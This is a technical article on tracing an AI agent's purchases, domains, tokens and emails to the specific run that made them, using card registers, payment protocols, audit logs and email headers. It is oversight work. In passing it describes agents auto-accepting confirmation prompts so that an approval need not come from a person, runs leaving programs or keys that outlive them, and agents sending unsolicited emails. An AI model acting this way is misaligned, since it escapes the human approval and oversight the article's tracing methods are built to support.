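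The server also has to answer within two seconds. If it doesn't, Stripe by default applies the card's standing rules, so a payment can go through without a register entry. The firm can fill the gap using another message, which Stripe sends after it creates an authorisation.

If run 31 tries to pay with run 12's card, the server will find no matching order in step 3 and can decline the payment. It would not detect that run 31 was using the card if run 12 were placing a similar order at the same moment.

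### The $11.28 charge with one card and with 40

Suppose first that all 40 runs share the company card. The register lists every run for that card, and any employee who has the card could also have made the payment. The firm finds that the payment was authorised at 09:12:06 on Monday. Run 12 ordered a domain at 09:12:04 and run 27 ordered another at 09:12:05, both from the same registrar for $11.28. The statement has two identical charges, and either run could have caused either one.

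The registrar may be able to settle the question by matching each approval code to an order number, if the runs logged their order numbers. Otherwise the firm has only a probable match. If run 12 had been the only run ordering from that registrar on Monday, the shared card would have caused less trouble, but the firm would still have had to search all 40 logs and rule out the employees.

Now suppose each run has its own card. The charge is on the card that run 12 held from 09:00 to 09:40. The firm opens run 12's log, finds the order at 09:12:04 and can read the instructions that led to it. Run 27's identical charge is on a different card, so the firm doesn't have to consider it.

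Finding the order in the log also suggests that nobody else had used the card. If run 12 bought two domains at the same price, the firm would need the authorisation entries or a separate card for each purchase to tell the charges apart.

With separate cards, a shop's fraud checks may flag an account that keeps paying with new cards, and somebody has to maintain the register. For 40 runs that regularly spend money, these drawbacks seem small compared with searching 40 logs.

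### Changed amounts, renewals, refunds and reused cards

**The final amount can differ from the approved one.** In Stripe's example, a shop gets approval for $75 and then charges $92. A search of the logs for $92 would find nothing, but the charge can be traced to the approval and from there to the run. A shop that sends an order in parts may also make several charges against one approval. In a force capture, where the shop claims money without a matching approval, the card may be the only link between the charge and the run.

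The firm has 110 days after the payment clears to dispute the $17 through Stripe. Stripe suggests that agents could detect such differences and file disputes themselves. In that case, a second run is involved in the same payment, and the firm should record both runs.

**A renewal arrives after the run has ended.** A year after run 12 bought the domain, the registrar charges the saved card again, and the charge has no matching tool call on that date. The card leads to run 12, which left automatic renewal on, but an employee may have since decided to keep the domain. It therefore helps to record in the register both the run that started a subscription and the person now responsible for it.

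If run 12 paid with a single-use card, the renewal will probably fail and the online shop could lose its domain. The firm can avoid this by putting each shop's renewals on a long-lived card and logging which run started each subscription. Card networks can also notify merchants when a customer's card number changes, so a renewal may appear on a replacement card that run 12 never held. The register therefore has to link the old card to the new one.

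**A refund comes months later.** Issuers can usually credit the account behind a cancelled card, so the refund may still arrive, and the old register entry will lead to run 12. If that run made several purchases from the same shop, it might not be clear which one a partial refund belongs to, but the shop's order number can help. If another run requested the refund, run 12 caused the purchase and the other run caused the refund, so a complete record includes both.

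**A second run uses the same card.** The time of the authorisation identifies the right run as long as the two didn't hold the card at the same time. A refund has its own date, so the firm has to find the original purchase first. If the firm keeps the run number in the card's metadata and changes it from 12 to 31 before run 12's Monday purchase clears, the final charge may come back with run 31's number. The firm can avoid this by never changing the metadata and adding a register entry for each authorisation.

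### What AP2's signed mandates contain

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to show that a user authorised an agent's purchase. Google developed it and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for signing in and proving identity. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A Checkout Mandate tells the shop which goods the agent may buy. A Payment Mandate goes to the companies that handle the payment. When the user is present, they approve the exact purchase and its payment. When the user is away, the process has more steps:

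1. The user approves open mandates with limits, such as certain shops, items or amounts. These also contain the agent's public key.
2. The agent finds something to buy, and the shop signs the details of the checkout.
3. The agent fills in closed mandates for that purchase and signs them with its private key.
4. The shop and payment companies check the signatures and the limits.
5. If the payment succeeds, they return signed receipts.

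AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires a closed Payment Mandate to contain the payee, the amount, the payment method and a transaction identifier, which is a hash of the checkout that the shop signed. The mandate can also include dates and fraud-risk signals. The payment receipt contains a payment identifier and can include confirmation numbers from the payment processor and the network.

In AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the Checkout Mandate contains the same checkout hash, which links the goods to the payment. After a successful purchase, the Checkout Receipt can also contain the shop's order number. The agent receives both receipts, so the operator can log these values next to the step that placed the order. This would link the payment to the step just as well as an idempotency key does, and the shop wouldn't have to show the buyer its internal payment record.

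None of the standard fields identifies the run, however. An operator can't add a run number as another limit in the mandate, because AP2's *Agent Authorization* tells companies to treat any limit they don't recognise as failed. If the operator created a new key pair for each run, the agent's public key could identify the run, much like a card that only one run holds. But the protocol also allows all 40 copies to use the same key.

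AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and the one in its example lasts an hour. Short-lived mandates suit a separate key for each run. But AP2 also allows a mandate to cover repeated purchases, such as 12 monthly payments. If several runs make those payments with the same key, the operator needs a log of which run made each one. The specification also doesn't cover how one shopping agent hands a mandate to another, so it doesn't establish how to trace a purchase passed between agents.

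The mandates are better evidence of whether the user permitted a payment than of which run made it. They could help settle whether a user approved an $11.28 purchase, which is part of what Luitel's five conditions require.

### The card networks' schemes for agents

Visa Intelligent Commerce has a similar gap. An agent pays with a token, a substitute for the consumer's card number. The company that requests tokens registers with Visa as an AI agent and has a Token Requestor ID. If an agent provider connects directly, the ID identifies that provider. If it connects through an agent enabler, which handles the technical connection for several providers, the ID identifies the enabler, and a separate relationship identifier distinguishes the enabler's customers.

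These identifiers can lead to a provider and a consumer's card, but 40 copies of the same branded agent could share them, so they may not identify a single run. The consumer also approves a purchase instruction before the agent obtains payment details. An operator that logs which run used each instruction could itself match the payment to the run.

Visa also has a scheme for recognising agents on merchants' websites. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the agent signs its request to a shop, which checks the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat reports that the agent also sends information on whether it intends to browse or buy, whether the consumer has an account with the shop and, optionally, payment details. Neither the signature nor this information identifies the run.

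Mastercard lets approved agents submit a token through the ordinary card fields on a checkout form, so shops don't have to change their websites. It also developed Verifiable Intent with Google, which the FIDO Alliance describes as one protected record of the consumer's identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction. Comparing the instructions with the transaction would help in a dispute over whether the agent had permission to make the payment. The operator would still have to log which run produced the record to trace the payment to that run.

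### How x402 works

x402 makes payment part of an ordinary web request. It uses status code 402, "Payment Required", which has been part of the web's standards for decades but saw little use. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, explains the sequence. Suppose run 12 wants to buy a market report from an online service:

1. Run 12 requests the report.
2. The server answers with code 402 and a price.
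3. Run 12 repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation.
4. A facilitator, which processes x402 payments, checks the authorisation and sends the payment to a blockchain. It also pays the blockchain's transaction fee.
5. The server delivers the report.

The blockchain records the payer's and seller's addresses, the amount, the currency and the time. Anyone can read this record, and it doesn't disappear after a few months as a company's log might. If each run has its own wallet, the payer's address can identify the run the way a card can. The operator would need to list each run's address in its register, since the blockchain doesn't record which run controls an address.

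An operator can often trace a payment to a single step of the run, too. Nearly all x402 payments use USDC, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. On blockchains such as Base, the signed authorisation for a USDC payment normally includes a random one-time number, which the blockchain also records. An operator that logs this number can match the payment to the tool call even if all 40 copies share a wallet.

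The reply to the buyer is weaker evidence. *x402 Cryptographic Receipts*, an Internet-Draft, points out that version 2 of x402 returns a reference from the facilitator instead of a receipt that can be verified on its own. An auditor with the reply would still need to contact the facilitator to validate it.

Public registries could help outsiders identify an agent's owner. In a registry based on ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, people can publish entries for their agents. Hodge notes that people can use such registries to claim an agent's address, but that these claims are voluntary and unverified, and that most participants don't make them. Even an accurate entry would normally identify only the agent or its owner, so the firm would still have to work out which of the 40 copies paid.

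### A draft that ties an x402 payment to an action

A blockchain record can show that run 12's wallet paid for something without showing why. *Self-Verifiable Retention Chain for Payment Receipts* (Hopley, 2026) proposes a way to tie the payment to the agent's action. Like Hood's AGTP, the proposal is an Internet-Draft by one person. This version was published on 25 June 2026 and expires on 25 December.

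The draft starts with a reference for the action:

action_ref = SHA-256(action type, agent identifier, scope, time in milliseconds)

The scope describes what the action covers. Software first puts the four values into a standard format so that any computer with the same values gets the same hash. Run 12 could log this reference when it decides to buy the report.

Once the payment settles, the software calculates a second hash:

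binding_ref = SHA-256(action_ref, settlement_ref, transition_hash, retention_chain_ref)

The settlement reference is a hash of the payment confirmation. The transition hash records that the action has reached the state "COMMITTED", meaning the payment has settled. The last value gives the record's place in a chain of receipts, which are linked by hashes much as in AGTP. If somebody later swaps in a different payment or action, the recomputed binding reference will not match the original.

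The action reference stays the same if the payment is reversed, so a refund could still be traced to the original purchase. Hopley (2026) lists a companion draft for refund receipts, which distinguishes full, partial and rejected refunds.

The draft has no separate field for the run. The operator could include a run number in the agent identifier, which can be any non-empty text. If all 40 copies used the same identifier, two that took the same kind of action in the same scope and millisecond could produce the same action reference.

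Neither the hashes nor a signature can show that the firm's software recorded the right run. Hopley treats a signature as a separate check and warns that a valid one doesn't make the binding correct. An auditor with only some of the receipts in a receipt chain can't tell whether others are missing, and a company could leave out the beginning of its chain and present the rest as complete.

### How many x402 payments come from agents?

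x402 payments are public, so researchers can measure them more easily than card payments. In September 2026, Hodge published an analysis for TRM Labs, which sells blockchain tracing. It covered payments on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains since May 2025 and found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements. That is an average of about 26 cents each. USDC accounted for 99.6% of the value.

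Much of this may not have been trade. TRM removed payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk payments from only one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. About $25.62 million remained.

TRM then used two tests to estimate how much of the remainder came from agents. Payers passed the permissive test if their payments went through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. To pass the strict test, they also had to continue this pattern for months and either have an entry in an ERC-8004 registry or have paid more than one seller.

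| Group | Approximate value | Share of screened payments |
|---|---|---|
| All x402 settlements | $52.7 million | – |
| Payments left after screening | $25.62 million | 100% |
| Apparently from agents, permissive test | $1.9 million | 7.5% |
| Apparently from agents, strict test | $150,000 | 0.6% |

Hodge also estimates agents' spending at roughly $5,000–11,000 a month in 2026. This fits the strict estimate, which averages a little under $10,000 a month over the whole period. The permissive estimate would be more than ten times as high.

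The range is wide because a simple script and an AI agent leave the same blockchain record, so the tests rely on guesses about how agents behave. Hodge acknowledges that requiring varied prices may exclude agents that repeatedly buy the same service. A script that buys several services at different prices could also be counted as an agent. The facilitator requirement does little to separate scripts from agents, because the analysis covered only payments through known facilitators.

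Other choices could make the estimates too low. An agent that spends several dollars at a time would fail both tests, and the initial screening would remove agents paying a new service with only a few customers. TRM doesn't report checking its tests against payers known to be agents or scripts. The 0.6% and 7.5% figures therefore come from two definitions, and the true share could lie outside that range.

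TRM also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells monitoring and Hodge concludes that agent payments will need better registration and monitoring. However, a finding that agents spend very little on x402 is unlikely to exaggerate the size of that market.

The strict test may be especially bad at detecting agents whose operators keep good records. If the firm gave each of its 40 runs a new wallet and retired that wallet when the run ended, the firm could trace every payment to a run. But each wallet would be active for months only if its run lasted that long, so the strict test would exclude most or all of them.

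## How are domains, hosting and other accounts traced to one run?

Only one customer can hold a domain name at a time, so the name is a shared identifier. If the firm kept full trajectories for its 40 runs, it can search them for the unfamiliar domain, and a successful order for that exact name would identify the run that bought it. But some runs may have looked up the name without buying it, and the logging software may have left out the text of the order. In that case, the firm needs the registrar's log, which can show the API key that placed the order.

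A search for a domain name should cover the agent's tool calls as well as the user's instructions, because agents sometimes buy the wrong name. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* quotes a viewer of a demonstration video in which the user asked for superseal.club and the agent took superseal.cc. Searching that user's instructions for superseal.cc would find nothing.

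### What anyone can look up

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, sets rules for registrars that sell domains with generic endings such as .com and .shop. Its *Registration Data Policy* (2026) requires them to collect the domain holder's name, postal address, phone number and email address, but much of this doesn't appear in a public lookup.

| Information | What a public lookup shows |
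|---|---|
| Domain, registrar, creation and expiry dates | Always visible |
| Name servers | Visible if the domain has any |
| Holder's country, and state or province if collected | Visible |
| Holder's organisation | Visible if the holder agrees; otherwise the registrar may hide it |
| Holder's name, street, postal code and phone number | Hidden if the registrar redacts personal data |
| Holder's email address | With redaction, a forwarding address or web form |
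| Customer account, payment card, API key | Not part of the public data |

Registrars must redact personal data where the law requires it, and may redact it elsewhere for commercial reasons. The German registrar INWX hides even the organisation by default, according to its *Important updates to the ICANN Registration Data Policy*. A lookup of the unfamiliar domain might therefore show a registrar, a creation time and "Texas, US", which fits the firm and many other customers.

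Full contact details might identify the firm but probably not the run. Cloudflare, which sells domains and hosting, lets software order domains directly. Its *Registrar API* explains that an order uses the account's default contact unless the caller supplies another, so domains from all 40 runs would normally have the same holder.

A run could instead give the registrar an email address unique to that run, which the registrar would keep in its private records. But the address has to keep working after the run ends. ICANN's *Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2023) requires registrars to verify the holder's email address or phone number within 15 days. If the holder doesn't respond, the registrar must check the details manually or suspend the domain. If a firm closes run 12's mailbox on Monday, its new shop could be offline two weeks later. A permanent default contact is safer because registrars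 generally don't have to recheck details they have already verified.

Certificate logs are another public source. Browsers need a website's certificate to open a secure connection, and Chrome and Safari reject certificates that lack proof of submission to public logs. Each log entry contains the certificate's domain names, issuer, serial number and validity dates. It can reveal subdomains and roughly when a secure site was first set up, but an ordinary certificate doesn't identify the person or program that requested it. If run 12 obtained the certificate itself, its trajectory may contain the same serial number. More often, the hosting company obtains the certificate automatically, so it doesn't appear in the trajectory.

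### What the registrar and the DNS host record

A registrar's private records are more useful because the registrar has to bill somebody. According to a letter from European data protection authorities, posted on internetnews.me, ICANN's proposed retention rules would cover log files and billing records with the "means and source of payment". ICANN's *RAA Data Retention Elements* (2015) lists billing disputes and chargebacks among the reasons for keeping customer data.

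Cloudflare's interface charges every order to the account's default payment method, so giving each run its own card doesn't help, and the payment record may not show which run placed an order. But the request contains an API token, which can identify the run.

Cloudflare's *Logs Audit* lists the fields in the log of changes to a customer's account. Several are useful for a join:

- `token_id` and `token_name` identify the API token.
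- `context` gives the method of authentication, such as an API token or the web dashboard.
- `ip_address` is the network address the request came from.
- `cf_ray_id` is Cloudflare's identifier for the individual request.
- `user_agent` is a line of text in which the caller's software describes itself.

The token identifies the run if no other run has it. The request identifier can be used to find the step if the operator's software logged the same identifier from Cloudflare's reply. An operator could also put the run and step numbers in the user-agent text, which Cloudflare would store in its log. This is an unusually easy way to get a reference into another company's records, but any caller with the token could write a false reference.

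The token fields apply only to API tokens and OAuth tokens. If the runs use Cloudflare's older Global API Key, the log lists the credential type and the user the key belongs to. Some entries don't include the credential type.

Cloudflare's *Audit Logs* says the log covers about 95% of the company's products and keeps entries for 18 months. The log doesn't yet record requests that only read data, so it won't show which runs merely searched for a domain name. A firm that plans to rely on the log should buy one cheap domain and check that the order appears with the right token.

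Buying a domain and putting a website on it are separate actions. The second usually means changing settings at the DNS host, the company that runs the name servers. If Cloudflare is both registrar and DNS host, one log may contain both actions. If the firm uses different companies, the registrar's log will identify the buyer, and the DNS host's log will contain the change that made the site visible.

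### One API key for each run

To use these logs for tracing, the software that starts run 12 can create a token called "run-12", limit its permissions and set it to expire when the run is due to end. It also records the token's identifier in the credential register. If the token appears beside a domain order in the logs, the firm can open run 12's trajectory.

The register should include each token's identifier as well as its name, since two tokens could have the same name. The firm can also use permissions to narrow the search. If only five of the 40 tokens can register domains, it can rule out the other 35 runs unless one of them used a credential other than its own.

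Creating and deleting a long-lived key for every run is tedious, and a forgotten key stays usable. Many services therefore let trusted software exchange a longer-lived credential for a temporary one. The launching software keeps the original, and the run receives the temporary one, which expires within minutes or hours. The exchange must include the run number, or the log may show only the role that all the runs use.

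Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, has a field for this. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a program can take on for a limited time. Suppose the launching software gives run 12 a role called "shopkeeper", and run 12 then takes on a second role, "dns-editor", to change a domain's settings. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, would record these values:

| Field | First role | Second role |
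|---|---|---|
| Role | shopkeeper | dns-editor |
| Session name | run-12 | Any name the caller chooses, such as "update" |
| Access key identifier | First temporary key | A new temporary key |
| Source identity | run-12 | run-12 |

Nobody can change the source identity once the first session has it, so it carries over to the second role. Both roles must permit its use. If the second role doesn't, AWS refuses the request, which is better for tracing than letting the run continue without its run number.

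An operator that didn't set a source identity can still trace the run through key identifiers. The log entry for a role change contains the caller's old and new key identifiers, so an investigator can work backwards from "dns-editor" to "shopkeeper" and then to the launching software. This takes longer and fails if an entry is missing.

The source identity doesn't extend to everything a run creates. If run 12 creates a permanent AWS user with its own access key, later actions with that key won't carry run 12's source identity. But the log entry for the key's creation contains both run 12's source identity and the new key's identifier, so the firm can watch for such entries and add each new key to its register.

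### Shared keys and keys that outlive their runs

If all 40 runs use one token, Cloudflare's log will show the same `token_id` for every domain they buy, and may show the same network address. The firm can still separate the orders if it logged the request identifiers, or if the domain name appears in only one order. Otherwise it has to rely on timing and other circumstantial evidence.

Tracing a change is also harder when a token still works after its run ends. Suppose run 12 ends at 09:40, and its token is used to change a domain's settings at 14:00. Run 12 may have left behind a scheduled program that made the change, in which case run 12 caused it despite having ended. Or run 31 may have found the token in a shared file and used it. The token is the same in both cases, so the firm needs to check the program's code, run 31's log and the network address the change came from.

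Setting the token to expire when the run ends prevents most of these cases, but it can also break a website that relies on the token. A site that has to keep working after the run should have a separate credential with its own entry in the register.

### The protocol from Cloudflare and Stripe

On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare and Stripe launched a protocol that lets an agent obtain an account, a domain and an API token for its user. It works through Stripe Projects, a command-line tool for buying and managing online services. Cloudflare (2026) describes three components, which run 12 would use as follows:

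1. **Discovery:** run 12 lists the available services and finds `cloudflare/registrar:domain`.
2. **Authorization:** Stripe confirms the user's identity to Cloudflare. If the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one. If it has one, the user grants access through OAuth. Cloudflare then returns credentials to Stripe's tool.
3. **Payment:** Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, so Cloudflare can bill the user without giving the agent the card number.

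Cloudflare then registers the domain, and run 12 can use its API token to put a site online. Each stage leaves an identifier, but most of them lead to the user rather than to the run.

| Stage | Identifier | Who stores it | What it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Name of the service | The operator, if it logs the command | A product |
| Authorization | Cloudflare account and its link to Stripe | Cloudflare and Stripe | The user |
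| Payment | Payment token for one provider | Stripe and Cloudflare | The user's payment method |
| Creating the service | Resource identifier | Stripe and the project's files | The project |
| Access | API token or other credential | The provider, Stripe and the project's files | The project, or a run if only that run receives it |

The provider may have no record of the discovery stage. According to *Stripe* (Mestci, 2026), a post for the hosting company Render, the system refreshes each provider's catalogue every ten minutes. Run 12's search would probably read that stored catalogue without sending Cloudflare a request.

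A provider account lasts much longer than a run. Stripe keeps the account linked until somebody removes the link, and new projects can reuse it. For example, RevenueCat, which manages app subscriptions, adds a customer's second app to their existing account, according to its *Stripe Projects quickstart*. If 40 runs act for one user, their purchases may all end up in one account at each provider.

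A Stripe project represents one app. In the example, each run manages a different shop, so a separate project for each shop would narrow the search to that shop's runs. The firm would still need dates to tell this week's run from last week's.

The way the tool handles credentials makes it harder to give each run its own key. Stripe advertises settings that are portable across machines, teammates and agents. E2B, which provides isolated computers for running agents' code, tells users to sync the project's credentials when a new agent session starts. A new run could therefore receive the same key as an earlier one.

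E2B's instructions also include a command that issues a new key and revokes the old one. An operator could use it before each run and log the new key's identifier. This works only if runs on a project don't overlap, because issuing a key for a second run would revoke the one the first is still using.

The project's files may also help link a resource to the run that created it. Stripe tells teams to save the file containing resource identifiers in version control, which keeps a history of changes. If an agent commits that file right after creating a resource, the firm can find the commit where the identifier first appeared. With GitHub's cloud agent, the commit would also link to the session's logs.

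### Spending limits and approvals under the protocol

Stripe sets a default limit of $100 a month for each provider, so purchases from three providers could reach $300 a month. If the 40 runs share a Stripe account, they also share these limits. Eight domains at $11.28 from one provider would cost $90.24, and a ninth would exceed the limit no matter which run ordered it. Stripe's spending report groups charges by month and provider, so it doesn't show which run spent the money.

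A recorded approval may not have come from a person. InfoQ lists accepting the terms of service among four actions that still require human input. But Stripe's tool has one option that accepts a provider's terms without a prompt, and another that accepts confirmation prompts automatically. An agent could add either option to a command, so the operator should log the full command as well as the approval.

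Companies that build their own products on this system can use a newer interface. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, which covers a November 2026 private preview, tells a company to call the interface from its own server, never directly from an agent. The server stores each intended purchase before sending it, and also stores the user's approval and the identifiers that Stripe returns. Adding a run number to this record would link each purchase to the run that caused it, which the protocol does not do.

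The operator has to keep that record itself because callers have no documented way in the preview to attach their own tracking reference or idempotency key to a purchase. InfoQ reports that the developer Patrick Hughes recommended such keys for every action that spends money. If the connection drops, Stripe says to mark the purchase for review and check which resources now exist. If software repeats the order anyway, one decision in run 12 could produce two resources and two charges.

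A caller can put the run number in a new resource's name, but nobody checks it, as with payment metadata. The wider protocol may eventually offer something better, but Stripe had not yet published the specification when it was discussed in a talk, according to Mestci's August 2026 post about that talk.

### Finding the run behind the unfamiliar domain

The firm should start with the list of domains in its registrar accounts, because the public record may not show whether it owns the domain. If the domain isn't on the list, a stranger may own it, or an agent may have opened an account that isn't in the firm's register.

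Suppose the firm's Cloudflare account lists the domain as created at 09:12 on Monday. The audit log shows that the order was placed with the token "run-12", the credential register shows that run 12 held that token, and run 12's trajectory contains an order for the same domain name. Run 27 bought a domain a second later, but the two purchases can be told apart by domain name.

Run 12 bought the domain, but the site went live three weeks later. The log shows that the DNS settings were changed that day using run 31's token, and run 31's trajectory contains the change. If the complaint is about the purchase, the firm should read run 12's instructions, but if it is about the website's content, run 31 and the hosting company's record of who uploaded the pages are better places to start.

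The site can stay online when neither run is active. When run 12's token expires, the domain remains registered, and the host may keep renewing the site's certificate. Unlinking a provider from Stripe doesn't delete the resources either, and Stripe warns that the provider may still accept old tokens. Somebody has to shut down the site and cancel its services separately.

How long the domain lasts depends partly on how the agent bought it. Cloudflare turns automatic renewal on by default in its general service, but off by default for orders through its Registrar API. A domain that run 12 bought through the API would normally expire after a year unless an employee renewed it.

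A domain will outlast the evidence of its purchase if employees keep renewing it. Cloudflare deletes the order's audit log entry after 18 months. ICANN requires registrars to keep the data needed for transfer disputes for at least 15 months after they stop managing a domain, but its list of registration data doesn't include API tokens. The firm should copy the log entry into its own register before Cloudflare deletes it.

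The firm should also keep the domain's creation date. If it lets the domain expire and a stranger registers the same name, the registry will show a new date. A complaint about the stranger's website would still match the name in run 12's trajectory, but the later date would show that run 12 bought an earlier registration.

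## How are emails and phone messages traced to one run?

An operator that gives each run its own reply address can trace even a one-word complaint to the run that sent the email. Otherwise it has to rely on the email's header, a block of technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Texts and phone calls are harder to trace because they have no header in which the sender can put a reference, and phone numbers are harder to assign than email addresses.

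### What an email's header contains

Suppose run 27 sent the email that the stranger complained about in the example of the 40 runs. The firm's register links the random reference `r7k2` to run 27. A shortened version of the full header might look like this:

```
Return-Path: <bounce+r7k2-s88@firm.example>
Received: from mail.firm.example by mx.stranger.example;
  Mon, 2 Mar 2026 09:14:05 +0000
DKIM-Signature: d=firm.example; s=march; i=r7k2@firm.example; ...
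From: Shop <hello+r7k2@firm.example>
Message-ID: <20260302091403.88@firm.example>
X-Run-Ref: r7k2
```

The Message-ID is the best field for finding the step that sent an email. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008) requires each one to be globally unique. When somebody replies, their mail program copies it into the reply's `In-Reply-To` and `References` fields, so the reply can be traced to one particular email. The operator needs the same value in its log. An agent that sends mail through a software interface often gets an identifier back, but one that clicks "Send" on a webmail page doesn't see the Message-ID, so the operator's software has to fetch it from the Sent folder.

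The `DKIM-Signature` line contains the sending domain's signature. It covers the text and selected header fields, and the recipient's server checks it with a public key that the domain publishes. *DKIM Signatures* (Crocker et al., 2011) separates the signer's identity from the author's. A valid signature shows that firm.example took some responsibility for the email, but as with a signed order, any run reference in the email could still be wrong.

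The signature has an optional field, `i=`, for the user or agent on whose behalf the domain signs. Its value looks like an email address but doesn't have to belong to a real mailbox, so a firm with its own mail server could put a run reference there. The firm could also give each run its own signing key, but once it removed a run's public key from the domain's records, nobody could fetch it to check that run's emails.

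Senders can also add their own fields, such as `X-Run-Ref` in the example. Mail programs generally ignore these fields and don't copy them into replies. The signature protects such a field only if the sending server included it when signing.

Mail servers add `Received` lines to an email as they relay it. These lines can reveal the names of machines inside the sender's network, according to the IETF's draft revision of the mail-transfer standard. A machine name could identify the run if each run had its own machine. Mail sent from a webmail page will normally show only the provider's servers. A sender can also forge earlier lines, so the lines added by the recipient's own provider are the most reliable.

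The return path is the address for bounces (automatic notices of failed delivery), and it can differ from the `From` address. Bernstein explains in *Envelope information* that the return path normally travels separately from the header, and that the receiving system adds the `Return-Path` line when it stores the message.

Mailing-list software has long used a different return path for each recipient to find out which address failed. An operator can put the run and step in the return path instead. A bounce to `bounce+r7k2-s88@firm.example` then identifies run 7k2 and step 88, even if nothing else in the notice does. Moore's specification for delivery notices is meant to preserve enough information to identify the original email, but not all mail systems follow the standard format.

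### Aliases and mailboxes for each run

Each agent or run can have its own email alias, an address that delivers to a shared mailbox. Plus-addressing is an easy way to make one. Gmail and many other providers deliver mail for `hello+r7k2@firm.example` to `hello@firm.example` and keep the full address in the message. The software that starts run 27 can choose a random tag, write it in the credential register and put the tagged address in the email's `From` or `Reply-To` field.

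If the stranger replies "Stop writing to me" and deletes the quoted text, the reply still goes to the tagged address, which leads to run 27. Run 12 bought the domain, so the firm now knows that the email and the domain came from different runs.

As with a card, the firm should still check run 27's log, because another run may have used the alias or someone may have forwarded the email to the stranger. Random tags are safer than numbers because a mistyped digit in `+run27` could match another run. Some websites reject addresses with a plus sign, and a person can remove the tag before replying.

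An alias also helps trace purchases. If run 27 enters its alias at a checkout, the shop will send the order confirmation and delivery notices to that address. The shop's customer record will probably contain it too.

An operator can also give each run its own mailbox. AgentMail's *Inboxes* describes a service that lets software create thousands of mailboxes. Each mailbox can have up to 256 metadata entries, one of which could hold the run number. It can also have its own API key, which opens no other mailbox. The operator can label individual messages too, for example with a step number.

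AgentMail's sample code uses a fixed identifier, so repeated runs reuse the same mailbox. This prevents accidental duplicates, but the address no longer identifies one run. An operator can get a new mailbox for each run by including the run number in the identifier.

If the firm deactivates the mailbox when the run ends, it can miss later complaints. AgentMail doesn't deliver mail sent while a mailbox is deactivated, even after somebody reactivates it. It doesn't send a bounce either, so the sender wouldn't know that the firm had missed the complaint. The firm could instead delete the run's API key and leave the mailbox open, which would stop the run from sending mail with that key but let an employee read the replies.

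If an agent's mailbox is on the firm's own domain, the address identifies the firm to recipients. AgentMail's customers share its default domain, so an address there may, on its own, lead a recipient only to AgentMail.

### What survives forwarding and screenshots

Recipients can usually open an email's full header, but few include it in a complaint. The table shows what remains when they forward the email or take a screenshot.

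| Part of the email | Can the recipient see it? | Automatic forwarding by a server | Forwarding by a person | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's address | Usually, though some apps show only the name | Usually stays | Usually appears in the quoted text | Often visible |
| Subject | Yes | Stays | Stays, often with "Fwd:" | Usually visible |
| Message-ID | In the full header | Normally stays | The forwarded email gets a new one | Missing |
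| Domain's signature | In the full header | Stays, but fails if a server changes a signed part | Lost | Missing |
| Custom field | In the full header | Normally stays | Lost | Missing |
| Server path | In the full header | Stays, with new lines | Lost | Missing |
| Return path | In the full header | May change | Lost | Missing |
| Account sign-in and API key | No, only the sender's mail provider has them | – | – | – |

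Clicking "Forward" normally creates a new email with the old one copied into its text, so the firm can ask the stranger to forward the original as an attachment, which usually keeps the full header. If the stranger has only a screenshot, the firm may have to search its logs for the address, the subject and the approximate time.

The mail provider's records can settle a dispute over who used a mailbox. They may show that the email was sent with run 27's API key, or that an employee signed in and sent it by hand. The headers on the recipient's copy normally won't show which of these happened.

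### The AI Village email to Rob Pike

In AI Village, the nonprofit Sage gives AI agents computers, a group chat and a shared goal, and publishes their activity. Each agent has a Google Workspace account with its own email address. For the week of 22 December 2025, the project asked ten agents to perform random acts of kindness. They sent hundreds of unsolicited emails of appreciation, according to the project's own account, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025).

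One email went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, who angrily posted it on the social network Bluesky. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) describes how the programmer Willison traced it. He couldn't easily find the email on the project's replay page, but he saw in his browser that the page was loading what looked like full transcripts. He saved the data, searched it for Pike's name and had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, reconstruct the events.

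The log contains four progress reports from the agent Claude Opus 4.5:

| Time on 25 December (UTC) | What the agent reported |
|---|---|
| 18:37:38 | It had found Pike's address through a code change on GitHub and typed it in the "To" field. |
| 18:39:29 | It had typed the subject. |
| 18:42:26 | It had typed the text but not clicked "Send". |
| 18:43:34 | It had sent the email, and the Sent folder had gone from 58 emails to 59. |

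These reports agree with Pike's copy on the sender, recipient and subject:

| Detail | Project's log | Pike's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Claude Opus 4.5 | claude-opus-4.5@agentvillage.org |
| Recipient | Rob Pike, at a golang.org address | "to me", in Pike's mailbox |
| Subject | "Thank You for Go, Plan 9, UTF-8, and Decades of Unix Innovation" | The same |
| Time | 18:43 UTC, or 10:43 AM in the agent's mailbox | 5:43 AM |

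Willison hides the first half of the recipient's address, and Pike's copy shows only "to me", so the match on the recipient relies on Pike's name in the log and on his having posted the email.

The three times also agree once they are in the same time zone. The agent's mailbox used US Pacific time, eight hours behind UTC. Pike's mailbox must have been 11 hours ahead of UTC, which is Sydney's offset in December:

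18:43 UTC − 8 hours = 10:43 AM on 25 December

18:43 UTC + 11 hours = 5:43 AM on 26 December

The email includes the phrase "this Christmas Day", and Hawking writes in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* that Pike woke up to it on Christmas Day. In Pike's mailbox, however, the email is dated December 26.

An investigator could easily have got the time wrong by assuming that Pike was in New York, where 5:43 AM would have been 10:43 AM UTC, and reading the agent's mailbox clock as UTC. The two times would have matched, but both would have been eight hours too early. The log's UTC timestamps rule out that earlier time.

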